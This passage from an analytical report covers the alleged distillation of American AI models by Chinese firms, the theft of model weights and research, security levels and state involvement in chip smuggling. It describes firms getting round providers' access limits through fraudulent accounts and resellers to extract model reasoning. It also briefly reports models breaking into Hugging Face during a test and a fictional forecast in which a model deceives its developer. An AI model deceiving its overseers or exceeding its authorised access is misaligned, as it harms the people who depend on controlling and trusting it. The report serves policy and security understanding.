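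In January 2025, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, provided a clear public measurement of how well distillation works by training several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The smallest model did much better on MATH, an easier set of problems, scoring 83.9% against R1's 97.3%. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science where guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

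So a small student can learn routine mathematics from a strong teacher, but it has little room for knowledge of physics or chemistry. The student with 32 billion weights also saves less computation than its size suggests, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights to process each token. DeepSeek could train its students on R1's complete reasoning, but an outsider distilling an American model usually would not have that model's complete reasoning.

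### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' reasoning soon after R1 came out. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access limits, according to Just Security.

On 23 February Anthropic published much more detail, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the firms used resellers that spread the traffic across many accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, which focused on coding by AI agents. It moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million, on subjects including coding, data analysis and computer vision.

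DeepSeek's total was just over 150,000. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers. In others, it asked for politically safe replies to questions about subjects such as Chinese dissidents, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

Anthropic traced the traffic through network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It described this evidence but did not publish it, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. It did say other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

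On 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took up the complaint in a memo to federal agencies. He accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude since April, Tom's Hardware reported. That would be more than the other three firms combined.

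In July Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The release of Kimi K3 had just caused American technology shares to fall, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot replied that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture.

The fullest official account is an advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued on 8 September. It lists the American models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI each allegedly distilled. Z.AI, for example, allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

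According to SecureWorld's account of the agencies' allegations, DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with the help of models that included Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before any of those three existed. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released under the same names later in 2025. The dates matter because the agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, on the ground that it left out the cost of distilled data. Any distilled data used for the original V3 could only have come from older models, such as the GPT-4 versions on the list.

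The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is much weaker than saying the government ordered them, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction. Awareness alone would not make the campaigns economic espionage, since companies can act with their government's knowledge without acting on its behalf.

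A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said the country's progress reflected its own scientific strength, CNN reported. The Next Web reported that none of the six firms responded to requests for comment. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reported that China's commerce ministry had accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" in July and said the charges had no factual or legal basis.

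Chinese officials were less combative in private. At talks in Chengdu the same month, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft. An American official told Reuters that they made no concrete commitments, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

### What 16 million exchanges amount to

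MiniMax and Moonshot together made about 16.4 million exchanges. Lambert assumed that each exchange held between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for coding tasks with long reasoning. At that length, the two companies would have collected between 164 billion and 410 billion tokens of training data.

That is a lot for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens at that stage for its Olmo 3 model, and DeepSeek used about 4 billion (800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each). But it is very little compared with the trillions of tokens used in the first phase of training, when a model learns language and general knowledge. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, so even 410 billion would be less than 2% of that.

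The result depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. The agencies' advisory refers to billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which could mean an average closer to 1,000 tokens. The two firms would then have collected about 16 billion tokens, still enough for a serious fine-tuning set. Some exchanges would also have produced only a grade or a cleaned-up document, with little new text to train on.

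CNAS puts DeepSeek-R1's whole fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion tokens and uses Lambert's range to argue that each firm's share would exceed it "by orders of magnitude". An even split among the three firms would give each roughly 8 to 21 times that amount, which is closer to one order of magnitude. DeepSeek's actual share was far below the average, since its 150,000 exchanges would have yielded between 1.5 billion and 3.75 billion tokens.

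Lambert thinks DeepSeek's use of Claude had a negligible effect on its next model. This seems likely given what the prompts were for, but the small volume alone doesn't prove it, since 4 billion well-chosen tokens were enough to train the models distilled from R1.

The data was also cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, even 410 billion tokens would cost about $4 million, and resellers charge less than the official price. A Chinese company with money but too few accelerators is in effect renting American ones when it buys this data. Lambert observes that getting access to a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of GPUs and setting them up.

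### Is it the "critical core"?

In the advisory, the three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of the firms' effort but only indirect evidence of how much their models improved. If the claim is right, a firm that loses access to American models should fall far behind.

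CNAS argues that these firms are capable and face fierce competition, so using distillation would be a remarkable mistake if it didn't help. That is a good reason to think it does help, but distillation costs a few million dollars, so it would be worth doing even for a small improvement. CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts.

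It also argues that China lacks companies like Scale AI, which pay experts to write solutions and build practice problems for American developers. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, reached a similar view after visits to most of the leading Chinese AI companies. One team had tried local data suppliers and found their data too poor to be worth the trouble. The newsletter predicted that big firms such as Alibaba would need distillation less because they have data from their other businesses, though Anthropic's charge against Alibaba makes that harder to believe. It still described losing access as a temporary setback, since a data industry is much easier to build than an EUV machine.

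Lambert thinks the effect is smaller. In February he judged that distillation was probably not crucial to these companies' later stages of training, although it could bring large gains in a skill that a developer had not yet worked on. Using another model's answers effectively is also difficult. Researchers have often found that data from a strong teacher model makes the student model trained on it worse, and that the best teacher is a smaller model they had not expected to work best.

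By August Lambert thought the effect of distillation was falling. Good answers from a rival helped a great deal when fine-tuning supplied most of the improvement after the first phase of training. Reinforcement learning now supplies much more of that improvement, and it requires a company to have its own practice environments, software and compute. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes a Z.AI model that came close to the best American ones on coding tests that month. Z.AI said that it had kept the previous version's base model and only scaled up the later training, with more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. Lambert concluded that distillation was not the explanation. Z.AI's account does not rule out some distilled data in the later training, but such data could hardly explain most of the gain.

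CNAS gives a reasonable partial explanation of how a modest amount of distilled data can have a large effect later. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes, so a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Suppose a student model solves a certain type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets 16 tries at each problem. It will solve only 1.6% of the problems at least once. If training on a small set of a rival's solutions first raises its success rate to 5% per attempt, it will solve 56% of them at least once and have far more to learn from.

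A developer can also get started by paying people to write solutions, beginning with easier problems, distilling an open-weight model or running more attempts. DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 by reinforcement learning without any worked examples to imitate. These alternatives take time and compute, and saving both is probably the main benefit of distilling an American model.

In April, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. The models distilled from R1 seemed to have saved several times the compute on the science test and more than a hundred times on MATH, which suggests that a narrow test can greatly exaggerate the benefit. Epoch therefore looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method, so it accounts for at most a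 sixfold saving in that case. OpenAI's smaller models also come close to the larger ones they were distilled from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5 mini's only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch guessed from this that distillation might cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not ten-fold. It called the evidence patchy, and most of that evidence comes from companies distilling their own models or from models much smaller than today's best. If Lambert is right about the trend, the saving for a new frontier model may already be lower. Even a three-fold saving would be very valuable to a company short of chips. A saving of that size is compatible with his view that distillation isn't the main driver of these companies' progress.

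The disagreement is sharpest over Kimi K3. Kratsios and the three agencies say that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have had much influence on K3, though it could help later models. Moonshot may have collected answers from Fable 5 but gained little from them before releasing K3. Outsiders cannot settle the question without Moonshot's training records. CNAS acknowledges that a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

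In October 2026, Anthropic announced new safeguards that it said had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99% (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In late November, Reuters reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason.

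This is the best evidence for the agencies' view, because it links a particular delay to a loss of access. But the delay was short. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, then hoped to release it by the end of the year. On 23 November it released another model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing one. The same person said that the new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release of GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. These are anonymous accounts of two companies' internal plans, but they suggest that losing distillation delays a firm by weeks or a few months and that losing compute delays it longer, so "critical core" is too strong a description of distillation.

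### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

American officials usually call large-scale distillation theft. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the law is less clear. Copyright doesn't fit, because distillation copies none of a model's code and American law does not treat an AI system as an author. Patents don't fit either, and the leading AI companies have not claimed that distillation infringes theirs.

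Trade-secret law is the most plausible basis for calling distillation theft, but anyone with an account can get a company's ordinary answers, so it is hard to call them secret. The company's best argument is that a distiller who uses thousands of false accounts can learn far more than a normal customer could. An American appeals court let a similar claim go ahead in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where the defendants had allegedly collected insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code, and Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling would extend to distillation.

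Sokhansanj accepted that a case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full nonpublic reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. That is harder to maintain now. Lambert wrote in August that distillers do get reasoning out of American models, and that their data would be very hard to train on without it. In October, Anthropic announced that it had cut the amount of extractable reasoning, thereby acknowledging that outsiders had been able to extract it. A company that hides its models' reasoning and blocks attempts to obtain it has a much better claim to have taken "reasonable measures" to keep a secret. No court has yet decided the point, and a defendant could argue that text the model produces on request was never secret.

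Breach of contract is easier to show, since the American companies' terms forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models. But a contract claim against a firm in Beijing that signed up under false names is worth little in practice. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may be more useful. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to see information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A firm that creates false accounts after a provider has shut it out is in a weaker position. Sokhansanj compares its conduct to that in *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to get at protected records.

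Distillation itself is common. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had at least partly distilled OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil each other's models. OpenAI sells customers tools for distilling its own models. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described using about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 to prepare 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of double standards, saying that many American firms have distilled Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*.

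American AI companies would also be in an awkward position if they sued, because they trained their own models on other people's work. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books (Fortune, 2026), and authors and publishers are still suing several of its competitors.

Reverse engineering is generally lawful, but the six firms allegedly did it under false identities, after promising not to or after the seller had refused to deal with them. If the allegations are true, the fraud is the clearest wrong, and calling the answers stolen property adds little to the case. Treating the answers as property could also do harm, because a rule that gave AI companies ownership of what their models write would restrict American universities and start-ups as well.

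### Sanctions, bills and countermeasures

As of June 2026, American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026). In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish the companies responsible for it. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened financial sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, for distillation that "cross[es] the line into IP theft". The government could also try the 2022 trade-secret law that it used against Ding's company in October, but it would first have to decide that a model's answers or reasoning were trade secrets.

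By mid-October it had blacklisted none of these companies for distillation, according to Zhou. Diplomacy is one likely reason. Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House had held back from listing DeepSeek on those other grounds to avoid inflaming tensions with Beijing.

Congress is also considering limits on the government's own use of Chinese AI. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would place a similar ban on the Department of Defense and extend it to models substantially derived from Chinese ones, including by distillation. Chinese companies would lose some customers under these measures, but the measures would not stop anyone from collecting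 Claude's answers.

That leaves American AI companies to do most of the work of countering distillation. The April memo promised to share intelligence with them, and Sokhansanj suggests protecting them from antitrust claims when they exchange information about suspicious accounts. Such exchanges would help because a distiller that spreads its requests across several providers is hard for any one of them to recognise. In their September advisory, the agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, because a distiller who knew could look for another way to get the answers.

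Honest customers may also get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new detection system below 0.1%. If that rate applied to accounts, a provider with ten million accounts could wrongly flag up to 10,000. A company testing its software or a university running a large experiment may look much like a distiller, because it also sends many similar prompts in a short time.

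Anthropic has also asked other American companies to adopt similar defences, because distillers can move to whichever provider is least protected. Moonshot appears to have made such a move. According to the Hong Kong financial site etnet's summary of the November Reuters report, the company has found it increasingly hard to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and has started distilling Google's and Meta's.

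## Theft of model weights and unpublished research

A thief who copied an American model's weights would have the model itself, including all of its reasoning, whereas a company that distils the model collects only samples of its work. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards with some extra training. No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed, but some forecasters think that one could wipe out America's lead in AI. An intruder could also try to steal the code and data used to build a model, or its makers' unpublished ideas.

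### Weights, code and ideas

Stolen weights are useful immediately. A thief could run the model, adapt it to new tasks, and use its full output probabilities to distil its skills into smaller models.

A model with one trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, would be a file of about one terabyte. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have just enough to hold the file, and 16 would leave plenty of room for users' conversations. At $30,000 each, 16 chips cost $480,000, which a university could afford.

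Serving the public takes far more chips. If the model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, a token takes 10^11 operations. An accelerator with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 20% utilisation, can process 2,000 tokens a second. If 100 million customers each use 50,000 tokens a day, the average load is about 58 million tokens a second, which requires about 29,000 accelerators, and more at busy times. A shortage of chips would therefore stop a thief from competing with OpenAI for customers, but not from giving the model to a few thousand intelligence analysts or weapons engineers.

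Stolen weights also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American AI companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. After those months, a stolen model would be no better than one China had trained itself. The thief might spend some of that time getting it to run well on Huawei's chips.

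Stolen training code and data take longer to exploit than stolen weights. Engineers could read the code and borrow parts of it immediately, but to produce a model they would still have to train it, which can occupy 10,000 accelerators for months. Code written for one generation of chips loses much of its value when the next arrives. Data probably keeps its value longer, since a hard problem with a reliable solution stays useful until models can solve it easily. Data might also be what Chinese companies need most, if the data from local suppliers is as poor as some of those companies say.

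Ideas are the smallest of these targets and the hardest to protect, because a new training method may fit in a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. A thief who learned of this method before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

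Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that learned everything a rival had discovered in the past year could get about 2.8 times as much from its chips, making 10,000 accelerators as productive as 28,000. A thief is unlikely to get every idea, however, and would still need the accelerators, data and good engineers. An idea may give its owner an advantage for years, or for only a few weeks before somebody else thinks of it.

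### Known thefts and leaks

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That appears to be true for frontier models but not for AI models in general. In October 2022 intruders broke into NovelAI, a small American company, and copies of its image-generating model soon circulated online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its older language models.

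The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, for what it said were other reasons.

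More incidents followed in 2026. In March, documents describing Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet released, leaked from the company (Curry, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*, 2026). In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained an access key that let them use a preview of Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out and said they had not accessed the model's weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

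In February 2026, Google had not seen state-backed or similarly persistent hackers directly attack frontier models. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 8 September 2026, warned that hackers were increasingly seeking proprietary models and source code. CNN reported that Google described company AI assets, including weights, as "high-value targets for espionage, extortion, and resource theft". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reported that one Chinese state group was pursuing AI research at universities and at medical and military institutes in North America.

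ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes criminals who took a medical organisation's own AI models along with its drug research and demanded a ransom. Others took source code, prompts and scripts from a company that generates media with AI. So thieves have almost certainly obtained some private weights, though no frontier company has disclosed losing any.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Criminals have to reveal a theft to collect a ransom, but a government would have good reason to keep quiet and could run the model on its own machines, where no outsider would see it. The owner might not know either, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

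### RAND's five security levels

Companies and officials usually discuss this risk using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identified 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to a publication of the same title from Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

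| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | The standard operations of leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
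| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states make their top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for the rivalry with China, because level 3 cannot be relied on to stop a determined state. Even $10 million is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so it would hardly deter a government that wanted one.

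The scale measures what a company can withstand, so a company cannot reach a level just by buying a list of products. The precautions become much more burdensome at higher levels. At level 2 a company keeps its weights on servers and off its researchers' laptops, and by level 5 it needs isolated networks and specially built facilities.

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scale to ideas, which are harder to protect because they are in people's heads as well as in files. They mainly recommend dividing research so that few people know all of it. At level 5, staff who hold the most sensitive ideas would need government-style vetting, could not work from home and might have to live on site. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such measures would be costly but disagreed about whether the added security was worth it. Researchers who cannot discuss their work with colleagues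 are likely to make slower progress, so these measures could reduce a company's lead.

### What the companies can stop

Anthropic has published the most specific claims. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's own "ASL-3" standard, introduced in May 2025. The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, which makes it similar to RAND's level 3. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that develop new methods for a particular target. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could reliably stop such attackers.

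Anthropic has recommended that the industry reach RAND's security level 4 and guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some other companies have committed to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Anthropic had set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic's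 own documents establish the original date, so nobody else can confirm the delay. But Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying training to protect its weights, and it could have faced legal trouble if that statement was false.

Outside assessors also have difficulty verifying the security claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of the companies' safety policies, gave Anthropic 10% on one criterion because it had set no measurable threshold for its protections. Anthropic's August risk report lists ten security controls but omits the company's caveats on six of them. Anthropic has good reason to withhold these details, which would help an attacker, but readers have to take its word for how well the controls work.

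Level 5 is still some way off. A group of specialists published the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to put some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, though it had done less on the physical security that should accompany them.

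Many specialists think companies cannot prevent such theft alone. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere what would improve AI security most. The top answer was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, but the company has less to gain from this recommendation than from others in the paper.

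### Could one theft erase a national lead?

Aschenbrenner made his warning public in June 2024 in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He expected better methods to roughly triple the useful output of a given amount of compute each year. He thought American companies could get years ahead of China in these methods, a lead that might be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute, but only if they kept the methods secret. He believed they were failing to do so, and that leaked research was the most likely way for China to keep up.

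Aschenbrenner argued that weights would become decisive once a model could do an AI researcher's job. A country that stole such a model could run many copies of it to develop a better one, and might then match the United States even if it had been far behind. He wanted companies to start improving their security immediately, because strong protection takes years to build.

AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes China stealing an American company's model weights. The invented company, OpenBrain, has reached only RAND's security level 2 when its models begin to speed up its research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. China's leaders expect only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights. If they act early, they will get a weaker model, but if they wait, they may face better security. In early 2027 they steal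 Agent-2, a model that has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's research.

China doesn't catch up even in this story, because OpenBrain has more compute and soon trains a better model. By the autumn DeepCent is about two months behind, and this smaller gap affects OpenBrain's decisions. When OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model is deceiving it, some of its leaders are afraid to pause because DeepCent is so close.

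Sceptics can reasonably doubt both halves of Aschenbrenner's case. Important ideas often spread without theft. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later and published its method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. OpenAI says DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but stealing the idea itself could hardly have saved DeepSeek more than a few months. Less visible ideas, such as a better way to filter training data, may stay secret for longer, so they are the stronger evidence for Aschenbrenner's view.

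Whoever steals a model's weights can fine-tune that model, but training a successor takes machines, data and staff, which remain with the original developer. A country that relied on theft would have to steal again within a year, probably from a company that had since improved its security. At the current pace of AI development, a theft of weights would give China several months' use of a better model but not the means to keep up.

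### If AI speeds up AI research

This conclusion is less secure if the stolen model can help build its successor. Suppose the leader's best model triples the speed of its research, as Agent-2 does in the story, while the follower's own models raise its speed by 50%. In six months, the leader does research that would have taken 18 months at the old pace and the follower does nine months' worth, so the gap grows by nine months' worth. If the follower steals the leader's model but its smaller stock of chips limits it to twice the old pace, it does 12 months' worth and the gap grows by six.

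On these assumptions, the leader still pulls ahead after the theft, but a third more slowly. The follower's gain depends on how much better the stolen model is than its own. A stolen model adds little if Chinese models are only a few months behind and already do much of the same work, but it adds much more if the leader keeps a far stronger model to itself. Faster research also lets the leader replace the stolen model sooner.

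The other uncertainty is how much the best models could advance AI research by thinking and how much they would need to run large experiments. In the trillion-parameter example, 100,000 copies each working at 50 tokens a second would need about 2,500 accelerators, which a large Chinese company could spare. American export controls would do little to hold those copies back if they could make progress by writing code and running small tests. But if they had to confirm every promising idea with a large training run, they would soon be waiting for chips, as human researchers do now.

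There are signs that AI progress has begun to speed up. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, and that AI itself was responsible for much of the difference, according to WPXI. The estimate doesn't measure how much a thief could gain from stealing a model.

A theft would do the most damage if the leader then slowed down for safety, because a rival with a stolen copy could keep working. Amodei wants to use some of America's lead to slow down in this way. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes off other routes, including distillation. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for its broadest set of security improvements is 1 July 2027.

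## What the Chinese and American governments do

Most of the known and alleged thefts of AI know-how began with people or companies that wanted money or a competitive advantage, such as Ding, CXMT's managers or the companies that distilled Claude. The Chinese government's role differed from case to case, although American officials often blame "China" for all of them. That role affects which laws apply and who could have stopped the theft.

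### Orders, rewards, tolerance and benefit

In 2012 Jason Healey, an American specialist in cyber conflict, published a scale of state responsibility for hacking. Its ten degrees range from attacks that a government tries to prevent to attacks that its own forces carry out. Four degrees are enough to sort most cases involving AI know-how.

| What the government does | Evidence that would show it | Example |
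|---|---|---|
| Orders the act | Instructions, payments or equipment that officials gave the thief beforehand | Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer convicted in Ohio |
| Rewards it | Money, contracts or jobs that officials give for the technology without asking where it came from | CXMT's state funding, if Jeon's testimony is right |
| Tolerates it | Proof that officials knew and could have stopped it | The open resale of banned accelerators in China |
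| Merely benefits from it | A gain to the country, with no sign that officials knew | The Hao Global smuggling ring, on the public evidence |

Xu worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. He invited an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk in China and later asked him for files on jet-engine fans. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and American prosecutors could show a jury his messages. In Ding's case they had no comparable evidence, and the judge acquitted him of economic espionage.

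Rewards are harder to interpret, because an official who pays for working 18-nanometre memory gives companies a reason to either develop the manufacturing process or steal it. To show that a reward encouraged theft, an investigator would need evidence that officials suspected the technology was stolen or kept paying after they found out.

People who help China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) may not know they are doing so. Alex Joske, a consultant who studies China's security services, told the New York Times that the ministry is comfortable using people without telling them whom they work for. In September 2026, MI5 warned that a Chinese research institute was passing British academics' AI research to the ministry, and that more than 100 academics may have helped unwittingly, Mint reported. Others know but feel they have no choice. Lawyers for Liren Lai, who pleaded guilty in a case about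 recruiting American sailors as spies, wrote that a person in his position "is not free to tell the MSS no".

### The Ministry of State Security's campaign

In November 2026 Buckley and Barnes described what would be a state-ordered campaign to acquire advanced chips and gather intelligence about them. According to their sources, China's Ministry of State Security has made this a priority, and the minister, Chen Yixin, created a team for it that reports directly to him. The team has worked for at least two years to overcome American and allied export controls, partly by helping Chinese companies obtain and smuggle chips. It also collects intelligence on the chip industry and its suppliers.

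Everything known about the team comes from unnamed current and former officials of governments outside China. The officials are from Asia, Europe and the United States, so one government is unlikely to have invented the story. But friendly intelligence services share reports, so several officials could be repeating a single source. None of them has publicly tied the team to a particular chip shipment or theft.

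In April Chen called on readers of a Communist Party journal to "deepen the struggle against blockades" and to master technologies that "cannot be obtained by asking, buying or pleading". Xi Jinping has used almost the same phrase for years to argue that China must develop core technology itself. Chen's articles therefore show that export controls are a priority for the spy agency, but they are also consistent with an agency that mainly protects Chinese laboratories from foreign spies. In a more suggestive statement from 2024, the ministry said its officers were having success against Western attempts to confine China to low-end technology.

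The Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body that Xi set up in 2023, is responsible for the wider effort. It ranks above the ministries, and its head, Ding Xuexiang, is one of the seven members of the party's top committee. The commission coordinates scientists, institutes and companies, but does not publish its plans or budget. Most of this work is probably ordinary research policy, so the commission's role is not evidence that it directs theft.

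China has long denied such accusations and says it is a victim of American spying. When the campaign's most prominent alleged agent was publicly identified, the foreign ministry called the claims "pure fabrication".

### Smuggled accelerators

A smuggled accelerator can replace a great deal of know-how. It combines Nvidia's design, TSMC's manufacturing and South Korean memory in a working chip, and it runs Nvidia's software unchanged. But the buyer learns little about how to make another one, and has to find a new supply when the chip wears out or becomes outdated.

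The best documented smuggling scheme ran through Houston. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million in transfers from China. In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

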